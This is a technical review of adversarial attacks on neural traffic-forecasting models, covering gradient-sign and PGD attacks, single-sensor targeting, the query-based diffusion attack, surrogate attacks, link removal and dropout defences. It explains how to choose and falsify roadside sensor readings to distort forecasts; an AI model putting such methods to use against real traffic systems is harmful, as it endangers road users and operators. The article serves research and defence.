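# Adversarial attacks on traffic and other spatiotemporal forecasting models, and the defences against them

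## How traffic forecasters work and what attacking one means

Traffic forecasters predict speeds or vehicle counts on a road network, usually for the next hour or less, from the latest roadside sensor readings. Navigation services use these forecasts to choose routes and estimate arrival times, and road authorities use them to control signals. Since about 2017, the leading forecasters have been neural networks that combine each sensor's recent readings with those of other sensors along the road. This improves accuracy, but a false reading in one place can then spoil the forecast in another. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters readings, calculating the changes so that a few of them do as much harm as possible. Research on such attacks against traffic forecasters began around 2020, several years after attacks on image classifiers had become a busy field.

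### The forecasting task

A forecaster is a trained model that turns a window of past sensor readings into predicted readings for the next time steps. A sensor is one measuring point, often a wire loop under the road surface that registers passing vehicles. The research papers also call it a node or vertex, because they treat the network as a graph: a set of points with links between them. Each reading usually covers five minutes. The forecaster takes the last 12 readings from every sensor, an hour in all, and returns the next 12:

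$$\hat{Y}_{t+1:t+12} = f_\theta(X_{t-11:t},\, W)$$

Here $X$ holds the readings, $\hat{Y}$ the forecasts and $\theta$ the trained parameters. $W$ is a table with a link weight for each pair of sensors. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, compute the weight from the road distance $d_{ij}$ as $W_{ij} = \exp(-d_{ij}^2/\sigma^2)$ and set it to zero beyond a threshold. They use road distance because two sensors on opposite carriageways may be close together but record very different speeds.

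The usual score is the mean absolute error, or MAE, the average size of the gap between forecast and truth in the data's own unit:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

$\Omega$ is the set of readings that the sensors delivered, so it excludes missing values. The clean error is the MAE on untouched inputs, and the attacked error is the MAE on inputs an attacker has altered.

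### Three forecasters

Most attack papers test one or more of three models, which differ in how they pass information between sensors and through time.

*Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks* (Yu, Yin and Zhu, 2017) introduced STGCN, a model built entirely from convolutions. A convolution is a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood that uses the same weights everywhere. Each STGCN block has three layers: a temporal convolution that combines three successive readings from one sensor, a graph convolution that mixes in values from sensors up to two links away, and another temporal convolution. Gates, which are factors between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the data, control how much of each value passes on. Each temporal convolution shortens the series by two steps, so two blocks reduce 12 time steps to four, and an output layer turns those into a forecast for the next five minutes.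 With two blocks, a reading can affect forecasts up to four links away. To forecast further ahead, the operator feeds the first forecast back in as if it were a reading, so any error in it carries into later forecasts.

DCRNN, the model of Li and colleagues, is recurrent: it processes the readings in time order and carries forward a hidden state, a set of numbers that summarises the series so far. At every time step the update also draws on other sensors, through what the authors call diffusion convolution:

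$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(\theta_{k,1}(D_O^{-1}W)^k + \theta_{k,2}(D_I^{-1}W^\top)^k\right)x$$

Dividing $W$ by its row sums ($D_O^{-1}W$) gives the probabilities of a random walk from sensor to sensor, and the $k$-th power describes $k$ steps of that walk. The term with $W^\top$ describes a walk in the opposite direction. DCRNN uses both directions because a jam ahead slows the traffic behind it, and Li and colleagues note that downstream traffic influences future speeds more than upstream traffic does. An encoder processes the past hour of readings and passes its final state to a decoder, which produces the 12 forecasts one at a time, using each as input to the next. The model mixes information between sensors at every time step, so a reading from early in the hour can spread to distant sensors before the decoder produces its first forecast.

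Graph WaveNet does not rely on the road map alone. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*, give every sensor two short lists of trainable numbers, one for its role as a source of influence and one for its role as a receiver. From these lists, $E_1$ and $E_2$, the model computes a further table of links:

$$\tilde{A} = \text{SoftMax}(\text{ReLU}(E_1E_2^\top))$$

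ReLU removes the negative entries and SoftMax scales each row to sum to one, so training can link two sensors that no road directly joins. To handle time, the model uses dilated convolutions, which skip readings at a fixed spacing, so eight layers cover the whole hour. The model produces all 12 forecasts at once, without feeding any of them into another. Wu and colleagues inspected the learned links for Los Angeles and found that some sensors influenced most of the network. One of these stood near the intersection of several main roads, while a sensor on a single road had little influence.

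Wu and colleagues also measured how much forecasts improve when they can draw on other sensors' readings. On the Los Angeles data, Graph WaveNet's mean MAE over the 12 forecast steps was 3.58 mph without links between sensors and 3.04 mph with learned links and road links in both directions, a reduction of about 15%. An attacker can use the same dependence between sensors to change one sensor's forecast by altering the readings of others.

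### The data and the clean errors

Three datasets recur in the literature. METR-LA holds speeds from 207 loop detectors on Los Angeles County highways, from March to June 2012. PEMS-BAY holds speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, from January to May 2017 (Li and colleagues give these dates but call the period six months). *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) describes the third, PeMS-D4, as having 307 sensors that record flow, the number of vehicles that pass in five minutes. An MAE of 6 therefore means an average error of six miles per hour on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY but six vehicles per five minutes on PeMS-D4, so errors on the speed datasets can't be compared with errors on PeMS-D4. Researchers normally split each speed dataset by date, using the first 70% for training, the next 10% for choosing settings and the last 20%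 for testing.

The table gives clean errors in mph at three forecast horizons. The model figures come from Wu and colleagues, and the historical average figures come from Li and colleagues.

| Forecaster | METR-LA, 15 / 30 / 60 min | PEMS-BAY, 15 / 30 / 60 min |
|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 2.88 / 3.47 / 4.59 | 1.36 / 1.81 / 2.49 |
| DCRNN | 2.77 / 3.15 / 3.60 | 1.38 / 1.74 / 2.07 |
| Graph WaveNet | 2.69 / 3.07 / 3.53 | 1.30 / 1.63 / 1.95 |
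| Historical average | 4.16 / 4.16 / 4.16 | 2.88 / 2.88 / 2.88 |

The historical average predicts this Wednesday's speeds from the last four Wednesdays. It ignores today's readings, so altering them doesn't change its forecast, which makes it a useful baseline. Its error on METR-LA is 4.16, so a forecaster whose error under attack is well above that is doing worse than a method that needs no live sensors.

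Clean errors vary a good deal between papers, even for the same architecture. Graph WaveNet has a clean error of 3.04 on METR-LA, but *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) reports 6.35. Different handling of missing readings could explain some of the gap, as could other details of the set-up. An error under attack therefore means little unless it is compared with the clean error from the same experiment.

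### What the attacker may know and change

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the training data, so the model is already damaged when it goes into service. Usage varies, however. *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, 2021) describes altering a sensor's live readings as "poisoning" the sensor, although this is evasion.

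Liu, Liu and Jiang distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model, its inputs and the true future values. A grey-box attacker has the model and inputs but not the future values. A black-box attacker has only the inputs, and must either query the model or train a surrogate and use it to compute alterations that may also work on the real model. Liu, Liu and Jiang consider the grey-box case the practical one, since nobody has the future values at run time. Zhang objects that operators keep their forecasters private, so a real attacker would not have the model either, and treats white-box results as an upper limit on the damage. Zhang's assumption seems more realistic for a commercial navigation service, although published architectures and public traffic data make a surrogate fairly easy to build.

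Two budgets limit what the attacker may change. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change to any one reading, and the sensor budget $\eta$ is the largest number of sensors whose readings the attacker may alter, the victim sensors. An evasion attack is then an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{X'}\; L\big(f_\theta(X'),\, Y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |X'_{i,s} - X_{i,s}| \le \varepsilon$$

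with $X'$ equal to $X$ at all but $\eta$ sensors. $L$ is the loss, a measure of error such as the MAE, $Y$ is the true future, and $X_{i,s}$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at time $s$.

The $\varepsilon$ used in traffic attacks can be large. Liu, Liu and Jiang scale speeds to run from 0 to 1, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 and attack 10% of the sensors. They describe this limit as imperceptible, a word from image research, but half of the full scale can be the difference between free-flowing traffic and a jam. In the best-known image example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can encode. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun allow a milder 15 km/h, and later attacks take into account what a sensor could plausibly report.

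### The gradient-sign attack and PGD

The basic attack rests on an observation about linear models. If a model's output is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ and the attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, the output moves by $w^\top\delta$. With every change capped at $\varepsilon$, the attacker gets the largest rise by adding $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative. The output then moves by

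$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The sum grows with the number of inputs, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. The gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises with each input, takes the place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big)$$

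This is the fast gradient sign method, which requires one backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted form, in which the attacker replaces the true value $y$ with a desired output $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Against a forecaster, $t$ could represent a nonexistent traffic jam.

A single large step is crude, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and clipped the result to the same $\varepsilon$, a refinement that produced better attacks than the single step, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Forecasting papers usually call this projected gradient descent, or PGD, and cite a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues for it. With a mask $M$ that is 1 for victim sensors and 0 elsewhere, step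 $k$ is

$$X^{(k)} = \text{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(X^{(k-1)} + \alpha\, M \odot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(f_\theta(X^{(k-1)}),\, Y)\big)\Big)$$

Clipping moves any reading that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the nearest permitted value. Liu, Liu and Jiang take five steps of size 0.1, so a reading reaches the limit of 0.5 only if all five steps move it in the same direction.

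### Three sensors in a row

Suppose sensors A, B and C stand in that order along a road, and a linear forecaster predicts B's next reading as 0.6 times B's current reading plus 0.2 times each neighbour's. A and C have only one neighbour each, so their forecasts use 0.8 times their own reading plus 0.2 times B's. If traffic moves at 60 km/h everywhere, all three forecasts are 60 km/h.

An attacker now makes A report 45 km/h instead of 60. The forecast for A becomes 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60 = 48. The forecast for B becomes 0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 + 0.2 × 60 = 57, which is 3 km/h lower even though B's own sensor works correctly. C's forecast stays at 60. If the operator feeds these forecasts back in to predict one step further, B falls to 55.8 and C to 59.4, so the false reading now affects the forecast for a sensor two links away.

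By the linear argument, an attacker who controls both A and C can lower B's forecast by 15 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 6 km/h without tampering with B. Because the forecaster is linear, one gradient-sign step finds the best attack on B's forecast, and PGD's extra steps don't improve it. In the neural networks above, A's influence on B changes with the state of the traffic, so the extra steps help.

### The unknown future and the scattered sensors

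The gradient formulas contain the true answer $Y$. An attacker can see that a photograph shows a panda, but the traffic that a forecaster predicts has not happened yet. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun call this the temporal gap. In their example, an attacker who wants to spoil the forecast made at 11:30 would need the traffic conditions at 11:35, which the sensors record only after the forecast has gone out.

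The three sensors show what the attacker is missing. Say that B's next reading will really be 62 km/h. The clean forecast of 60 is off by 2, the attack lowers it to 57, and the error grows to 5. But if traffic is thickening and the next reading will be 55, the clean forecast is off by 5 and the attacked one by only 2, so the attacker has improved the forecast. For a single forecast and an absolute-error loss, the derivative makes this exact:

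$$\frac{\partial\, |\hat{y} - y|}{\partial x} = \text{sign}(\hat{y} - y)\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x}$$

The attack uses the future readings, $Y$, only to determine whether each forecast is too high or too low, which is recorded as a sign. An attacker who doesn't yet have $Y$ has to guess that sign for every sensor and every step ahead, or 3,900 guesses on PEMS-BAY. To make these guesses, the attacker replaces $Y$ with an estimate called a surrogate label. Defenders working with recorded data already have $Y$, so they can use white-box attacks for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs.

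The other obstacle is that traffic sensors are spread across a whole city, and corrupting one requires physical or network access to it. An image is a single file, so an attacker who can change one pixel can generally change them all. Zhang considers control of 20% of a city's sensors implausible. Liu, Liu and Jiang allow 10%, which is about 32 sensors on PEMS-BAY, and Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun restrict their attacker to a single sensor. The linear argument is weaker when the attacker controls few sensors, because the sum of weights then covers only a small share of the inputs and the attacker can no longer combine many tiny changes. This may be partly why forecasting papers use such large values of $\varepsilon$.

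When an attacker can alter only a few sensors, the choice of sensors matters. In the row of three, a false drop of 15 km/h at A lowers A's forecast by 12 km/h and B's by 3, while the same drop at B lowers A's forecast by 3, B's by 9 and C's by 3. The total is 15 km/h in both cases, but an attacker who wants to make C's next forecast wrong can't do it by altering A. Sensors in real networks differ far more in their influence, as the one near the Los Angeles intersection shows.

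## The first attacks on graph-based forecasters, 2020–2021

The first attacks on graph-based forecasters had to work without knowledge of future values and through the few sensors an attacker can reach. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun restricted the attacker to a single sensor. An early version of their work, *One Vertex Attack*, was on the reviewing site OpenReview by April 2021, when Zhu, Feng and colleagues cited it in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*. The later version, called the spatially focused attack, appeared that September. Zhu and colleagues allowed several sensors but assumed that the attacker can't see inside the model.

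### A target opposite to the expected traffic

An attacker without the true future cannot start by using the model's own clean forecast as a substitute, because the squared-error loss and its gradient would both be zero, giving no initial direction for changing the input. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun avoid this problem with what they call inverse estimation. The attacker estimates whether traffic at a sensor will be fast or slow and targets the opposite state, which is fast traffic if the expected speed is below the dataset mean and slow traffic otherwise. The attacker then minimises the distance between the forecast and that target, whereas a white-box attacker would maximise the distance between the forecast and the truth.

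In the example with a row of three sensors, B's expected speed is 60 km/h. If the mean speed in the data is 50 km/h, the opposite state is slow, so the attacker tries to lower B's forecast. This is the wrong direction if the forecast is already too high. If it is too high by $e$ and the attack lowers it by $d$, the error changes from $e$ to $|e-d|$, so the attack increases the error only when $d > 2e$. With a clean error of 5 km/h, the attacker has to lower the forecast by more than 10 km/h.

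The same arithmetic suggests that most of the added error comes from sensors whose forecasts change by a large amount. At a distant sensor, the attack changes the forecast by only a fraction of a km/h. If the clean forecasts there are too high about as often as they are too low, this change improves the forecast about as often as it worsens it, so the average error hardly changes.

The mean is also a crude dividing line. If it is 50 km/h, two neighbouring sensors with expected speeds of 49 and 51 km/h get opposite targets, even though a false reading nearby will usually push both forecasts the same way.

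### The search for the weakest sensor

Breaking into a roadside cabinet takes longer than five minutes, so the attacker needs a sensor that is worth attacking at any time of day. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun look for such sensors using a universal perturbation, a fixed set of changes that does harm on average over many input windows, whereas an ordinary adversarial change is fitted to one window. They score each sensor's weakness by how much a universal perturbation damages the forecasts when it is applied to that sensor alone.

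Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun use a genetic algorithm to look for the sensor with the highest score, instead of computing the score for every sensor. The algorithm scores a small group of candidates, keeps the best, makes new candidates by combining and randomly altering them, and repeats the process. On their network of 200 sensors, the search took 1,104 seconds, against 1,795 seconds for trying every sensor.

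Genetic search can miss the weakest sensor, and the under 12 minutes it saves matter little when the attacker does the calculation only once, in advance. The case for using it is stronger on larger networks or when the attacker wants more than one sensor. At about nine seconds per score, trying all 19,900 pairs among 200 sensors would take some 50 hours.

Once the search has found the weakest sensor, $i^*$, the attacker discards the universal perturbation and computes a new one for the current traffic. In outline, the problem is

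$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\| f_\theta(X + M_{i^*} \odot \delta) - \tilde{Y} \big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_s| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde{Y}$ is the opposite state, $\delta_s$ is the change to the reading at time $s$, and the mask $M_{i^*}$ is zero for every sensor except $i^*$. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun call the attack white-box because it needs the model's gradients. Under the definitions given earlier, it is grey-box because the attacker does not use the future values.

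### What one sensor can do

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun tested the attack on 200 sensors from PeMS, the Californian measurement system that also supplied PEMS-BAY. Changing one sensor's readings by up to 15 km/h raised the relative error by 15.2% for STGCN, 16.7% for DCRNN and 15.5% for Graph WaveNet. Shifting every sensor's readings by 2 km/h raised the error by about as much, but that shift totals 400 km/h across the network, roughly 27 times the change at the single sensor.

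The percentages are relative increases in a small error. A model whose forecasts are wrong by 5% on average would be wrong by about 5.8% under the attack. At 60 km/h, the average error would rise from 3.0 to 3.5 km/h, which few drivers would notice. If DCRNN's hour-ahead error on PEMS-BAY rose by the same 16.7%, it would go from 2.07 to 2.42 mph, still lower than the 2.88 mph error from forecasting with the historical average. But these are averages over the whole network, and the error at some sensors rises by far more than 15%, which matters more to an attacker who wants to spoil the forecast on one stretch of road.

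The choice of sensor made a large difference. When Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun attacked the sensor with the most links, STGCN's error rose by only 4.5%, less than a third of the increase from the weakest sensor. This may be partly because of how these models weight links. DCRNN, for example, divides each sensor's link weights by their sum, so a sensor in a dense cluster is one of many sources for each of its neighbours, while a sensor on a sparse stretch may be one of two. Link counts are therefore of little use for choosing which sensors to attack or guard.

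### The diffusion attack

Zhu and colleagues begin with a stunt by the artist Simon Weckert, who slowly pulled a handcart of 99 smartphones running Google Maps along an empty street. Google Maps registered the phones as 99 slow vehicles and marked the street as congested. Weckert didn't know what model Google used and didn't optimise anything. Zhu and colleagues also imagine hacked roadside units that help one group of vehicles at the expense of others, and ride-hailing drivers who collude to report false speeds so that the platform sends them more orders.

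Their diffusion attack alters a few sensors in order to degrade forecasts across the whole network. In earlier attacks on graph models, by their account, an attacker typically changed the features of all the nodes in order to fool the model about one of them, and the diffusion attack turns this round. The attacker solves

$$\max_{U,\,z}\; \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(U) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\varepsilon^- z_i x_i \le u_i \le \varepsilon^+ z_i x_i, \quad \sum_i b_i z_i \le B$$

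Row $u_i$ of the table $U$ holds the changes to sensor $i$'s true readings, $x_i$. The variable $z_i$ is 1 if sensor $i$ is a victim and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the sensor's importance, and $\phi_i$ is how far its forecast moves. Attacking sensor $i$ uses $b_i$ of a total budget $B$. This generalises the sensor budget $\eta$, under which all sensors count as equally hard to reach.

Zhu and colleagues measure how far the attack moves the forecast from the clean one, so they don't need the true future speeds. They argue that the clean forecast must be fairly accurate, since otherwise nobody would need to attack it. In the experiments, the attacker always tries to lower the predicted speeds so that the model forecasts a jam that doesn't exist. Fixing the direction in advance avoids the problem of the zero gradient at the start.

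The experiments allow an attacker to cut a reading to zero or raise it by half, so a sensor on a fast road can report stopped traffic. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun allow changes of only up to 15 km/h, which may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

Later papers disagree about whether the diffusion attack is query-based or white-box. Zhu and colleagues describe a query-based, black-box method in which the attacker feeds readings to the model and sees its forecasts, but never sees the parameters or the true gradient. The journal version (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the method the same way, and their published code includes the query-based gradient estimator.

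That estimator is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. The attacker draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for every reading under attack. One query shifts all these readings by a small amount $c$ in the direction of their signs, and another shifts them the opposite way. The estimated gradient is

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\Phi(U + c\Delta) - \Phi(U - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}$$

where $\Phi$ is the quantity to maximise and $\Delta$ is the list of signs. The numerator is the same for every reading, so a single estimate is mostly noise.

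The row of three sensors shows how the noise cancels. B's forecast is 0.2 times A's reading plus 0.6 times B's plus 0.2 times C's, and all three readings are 60 km/h. The attacker doesn't know these weights and shifts the readings by 1 km/h at a time.

| Signs for A, B, C | B's forecast, shifted with the signs | B's forecast, shifted against them | Estimated weights of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
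| +, −, + | 59.8 | 60.2 | −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 |
| +, +, + | 61.0 | 59.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| +, +, − | 60.6 | 59.4 | 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 |
| +, −, − | 59.4 | 60.6 | −0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Average | | | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |

No single row gives the right weights, and three of the four have at least one wrong sign, but their average is exact. SPSA takes a small step after each estimate instead of averaging them first, and the errors cancel over successive steps as both the step size and $c$ shrink.

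SPSA needs only two queries for each gradient estimate, however many readings there are. Raising and lowering each reading separately would take 4,968 queries per gradient for 207 sensors with 12 readings each. Even so, Zhu and colleagues run SPSA for 30,000 rounds to compute the final changes, which takes 60,000 queries. An attacker who has to finish before the next readings arrive five minutes later would need to make 200 queries per second.

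It's also unclear where the attacker would send invented readings. Zhu and colleagues point out that current speeds and forecasts are both visible, so the attacker knows the model's inputs and outputs. But seeing them doesn't let the attacker test how the model responds to invented readings. Unless the operator offers an interface that accepts arbitrary inputs, the attacker can submit false readings only through the sensors, which allows one trial every five minutes. The experiments show what a few altered sensors can do to these models, but they don't show that an outsider could find the alterations. Zhu and colleagues advise operators to update their models often, because the attack relies on trial and error.

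### Spending the budget

The attacker also has to choose which sensors to alter, and with hundreds of sensors there are too many combinations to try them all. Zhu and colleagues treat the choice as a knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The attacker first runs SPSA for 100 rounds as if every sensor were under attack, records how far each sensor's forecast moves, and divides that movement by the sensor's cost. The attacker then adds sensors, highest ratio first, until the budget runs out, and runs the long SPSA optimisation on those sensors alone.

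The score is only a rough guide, because it measures how far a sensor's forecast moves when all readings are false, while the attacker wants to know how far all forecasts move when that sensor's readings are false. The two will often be correlated, since a sensor's own readings count heavily in its forecast. But a sensor that influences many others would get a low score if its own forecast is hard to move.

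Zhu and colleagues prove that in a model with $L$ graph-convolution layers, false readings affect only the forecasts of sensors up to $L$ links away, and they note that most models have three layers or fewer. Victim sensors that are far enough apart therefore don't interfere with each other, so the attacker can add up their effects, which supports picking sensors one at a time. When single sensors were altered in a test, forecasts changed mainly at the altered sensor and those one or two links away.

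This seems to conflict with Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, who report that changes at one sensor spread to a large part of the graph. Differences between the models partly explain this. DCRNN mixes information between sensors at every time step, and Graph WaveNet can link sensors that are far apart on the road, so the limit of a few road links doesn't apply to either in the same way. The density of the graph also matters. In the Los Angeles data that Zhu and colleagues use, a sensor has 14 links on average, so a range of two links can already reach much of the network.

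### Los Angeles and Hong Kong

Zhu and colleagues tested STGCN, T-GCN and A3T-GCN, each of which predicted only the next five minutes. T-GCN combines graph convolution with a recurrent network, and A3T-GCN adds attention, which computes how much weight to give each time step. The Los Angeles data came from 207 loop detectors over one week in March 2012, and the Hong Kong data from 179 roads over May 2020. Each attacked sensor counted toward the attack budget by its number of links, and the budget in the main comparison was 50. The table gives the average change in predicted speed across the whole network.

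| How the attacker picks sensors | LA: STGCN | LA: T-GCN | LA: A3T-GCN | HK: STGCN | HK: T-GCN | HK: A3T-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 14.61 | 8.74 | 20.42 |
| Most links | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 5.30 | 3.64 | 4.22 |
| PageRank | 2.41 | 2.11 | 2.61 | 9.42 | 4.84 | 5.54 |
| PageRank per unit of cost | 4.74 | 3.69 | 5.06 | 22.63 | 12.99 | 34.47 |
| SPSA score | 3.18 | 1.46 | 7.66 | 18.60 | 7.43 | 28.97 |
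| SPSA score per unit of cost (diffusion attack) | 5.46 | 4.36 | 12.74 | 23.34 | 12.21 | 32.86 |

PageRank, originally developed for web pages, measures a node's importance in a network, ranking it highly if other important nodes link to it. Zhu and colleagues give all the figures in km/h, but the Los Angeles data appear to be the first week of METR-LA, which records speeds in mph, so the Los Angeles figures may be in mph too.

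In Los Angeles, the diffusion attack clearly beats every other method. Its effect on STGCN, 5.46, is larger than the model's typical clean error, a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 4.30. RMSE squares errors before averaging them, so it gives large errors more weight than the MAE does. In Hong Kong, an attacker who ranks roads by PageRank and takes cost into account does slightly better than the diffusion attack on two of the three models. That attacker chooses sensors using the road graph, without querying the model, but still uses SPSA to generate the false readings.

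Much of the gain comes from taking each sensor's cost into account. Dividing PageRank by cost almost doubles the attack's effect on STGCN in Los Angeles and multiplies its effect on A3T-GCN in Hong Kong by six. Attacking the sensors with the most links has less effect than attacking random ones in every case, but these sensors have the highest costs by definition, so the budget covers very few of them. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence against targeting well-connected sensors than the single-sensor test, which did not involve cost.

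Zhu and colleagues conclude that forecasts for Hong Kong are more vulnerable and suggest that the city's drastic changes in traffic during the day may be the reason. A simpler explanation is that the same attack budget covers more of the network in Hong Kong. Roads in the Hong Kong data have two links on average, against 14 for the Los Angeles sensors, so a budget of 50 links covers about 25 average roads in Hong Kong, or 14% of the network, but only three or four average sensors in Los Angeles, under 2% of the network. The greedy method tends to select sensors with few links, so it can attack more than this in both cities, but an attacker in Hong Kong still controls a far larger share of the data.

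In the 2023 journal version, Zhu and colleagues extended the tests from two cities to four. Other researchers looked for better ways to choose which sensors to attack. Liu, Liu and Jiang used the model's gradients in 2022, and *STAA* (2023) used attention, on the grounds that earlier methods ignored how traffic changes over time. Later experiments raised doubts about whether the choice matters much.

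### Models trained with random omissions

Zhu and colleagues also attacked models trained with drop regularisation, which randomly leaves out parts of the data or the graph during training so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. In their experiments, Dropout removes sensors' readings, DropNode removes sensors from the graph and DropEdge removes links, each with a probability of 30%. A model trained with some sensors missing might also be less affected by false readings from a few of them. The table gives the average change in predicted speed under the diffusion attack, again with a budget of 50.

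| Training method | LA: STGCN | LA: T-GCN | LA: A3T-GCN | HK: STGCN | HK: T-GCN | HK: A3T-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No omissions | 5.46 | 4.36 | 12.74 | 23.34 | 12.21 | 32.86 |
| Dropout | 5.65 | 3.43 | 3.07 | 11.89 | 12.34 | 41.77 |
| DropNode | 6.86 | 3.49 | 18.59 | 14.53 | 11.63 | 11.44 |
| DropEdge | 11.60 | 2.79 | 6.18 | 25.84 | 11.43 | 91.77 |

No method helps reliably. Dropout weakens the attack in three of the six cases and strengthens it in the other three. Zhu and colleagues still recommend dropout, which weakened the PageRank version of the attack in all six cases.

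Some of the best results came with much higher error on clean data. Dropout cut the attack's effect on A3T-GCN in Los Angeles from 12.74 to 3.07, but it also raised that model's clean RMSE from 6.43 to 16.02. DropNode likewise raised A3T-GCN's clean RMSE in Hong Kong from 5.25 to 9.68. A model that ignores its inputs is hard to attack, but its forecasts are of little use. The most convincing success is STGCN in Hong Kong, where Dropout halved the attack's effect and slightly reduced the clean error.

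The largest figure, 91.77 km/h for A3T-GCN with DropEdge, comes from a city where the average speed is 45 km/h. Since the attacker was trying to lower the forecasts, many of them must have fallen below zero. An operator who rejected impossible speeds would catch this, so the figure is better evidence of the model's instability than of the harm the attack would do in service.

### Attacking through a copy

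The diffusion attack needs tens of thousands of queries to prepare an attack on a particular set of readings. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models* (Poudel and Li, 2021), the attacker queries the model beforehand, sending it 9,157 input windows and recording the forecasts. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on these pairs of windows and forecasts and uses it to compute the false readings.

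The data were hourly traffic flows from 150 sensors in Los Angeles, and the models predicted the next 12 hours. Poudel and Li used a 50-layer network of a type best known from image recognition as the surrogate, so the attacker didn't need to know the real model's architecture. The attacker could change every reading at all 150 sensors by up to 0.2 standard deviations.

The fast gradient sign method raised DCRNN's RMSE by 54%, from 770 to 1,186 vehicles per hour. It raised the RMSE of GCGRNN, a recurrent model that learns its own links between sensors, by 26%, from 530 to 670. Linear regression's RMSE rose by less than 3%, and the historical average's didn't change.

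Poudel and Li conclude that traditional models can be more robust. For linear regression, this is true only of the percentage change in error. Its RMSE with correct readings was 1,870, much higher than that of either neural network under attack. The historical average had an RMSE of 935, which was lower than DCRNN's under attack but higher than GCGRNN's under attack.

The iterative version of the attack, with ten small steps, did less damage than the single large step: 32% for DCRNN and 15% for GCGRNN. Many small steps usually work better when the attacker can see the model's gradients. Here they changed the readings only about half as much overall, because a reading pushed back and forth never reaches the limit. Small steps may also fit the surrogate too closely, which would make the attack transfer less well to the real model.

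### Removing links from the graph

All these attacks change readings. *AdverSparse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead removes links from the table $W$. It targets Graph WaveNet, which makes the test more interesting because the model's learned links might make up for the missing ones.

The attacker looks for a limited number of links whose removal raises the loss most. Each link either stays or goes, so gradient descent can't solve the problem directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM, which repeats three steps:

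1. The attacker lets removals be fractional and uses gradient descent to raise the model's loss, with a penalty for straying from the latest yes-or-no solution.
2. The attacker turns the result into a yes-or-no solution by removing the links with the highest values, up to the permitted number and only if the value is at least 0.5.
3. The attacker updates a running record of the gap between the fractional and the yes-or-no solutions, which pulls them together in the next round.

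The method needs the model's gradients and the true future speeds, so it is white-box.

In this set-up, METR-LA has 1,515 links and PEMS-BAY has 2,369. Removing the most damaging 10% of links raised Graph WaveNet's 30-minute MAE by 4.2% on METR-LA, from 2.682 to 2.794 mph, and by 4.5% on PEMS-BAY, from 1.310 to 1.369 mph. Removing 10% at random raised it by just over 1% on both. At 15 minutes on METR-LA, the optimised attack produced an MAE of 2.519 mph, almost the same as the 2.515 mph produced by cutting links between well-connected sensors.

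The attack added about a tenth of a mile per hour to the error, which is very small, although Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the impact as significant. Even under attack, Graph WaveNet's errors in this study are lower than the clean errors that Wu and colleagues originally reported, so the attack's effect is smaller than the difference between the two experiments. Losing a tenth of its road links was unlikely to ruin the model's forecasts, because its error rose by less than a fifth when Wu and colleagues tested it without any links between sensors.

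The more basic objection is that an attacker can't edit a road network. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun object to attacks on the graph, Zhu and colleagues keep the graph fixed because it can't easily be changed, and Liu, Liu and Jiang regard it as part of the model. A jam that blocks an important road changes the readings but not $W$, so Li, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of a removed link to such a jam doesn't really work. The operator computes $W$ once and stores it with the model. To change it, an attacker would have to break into the operator's system, and could then replace the forecasts directly.

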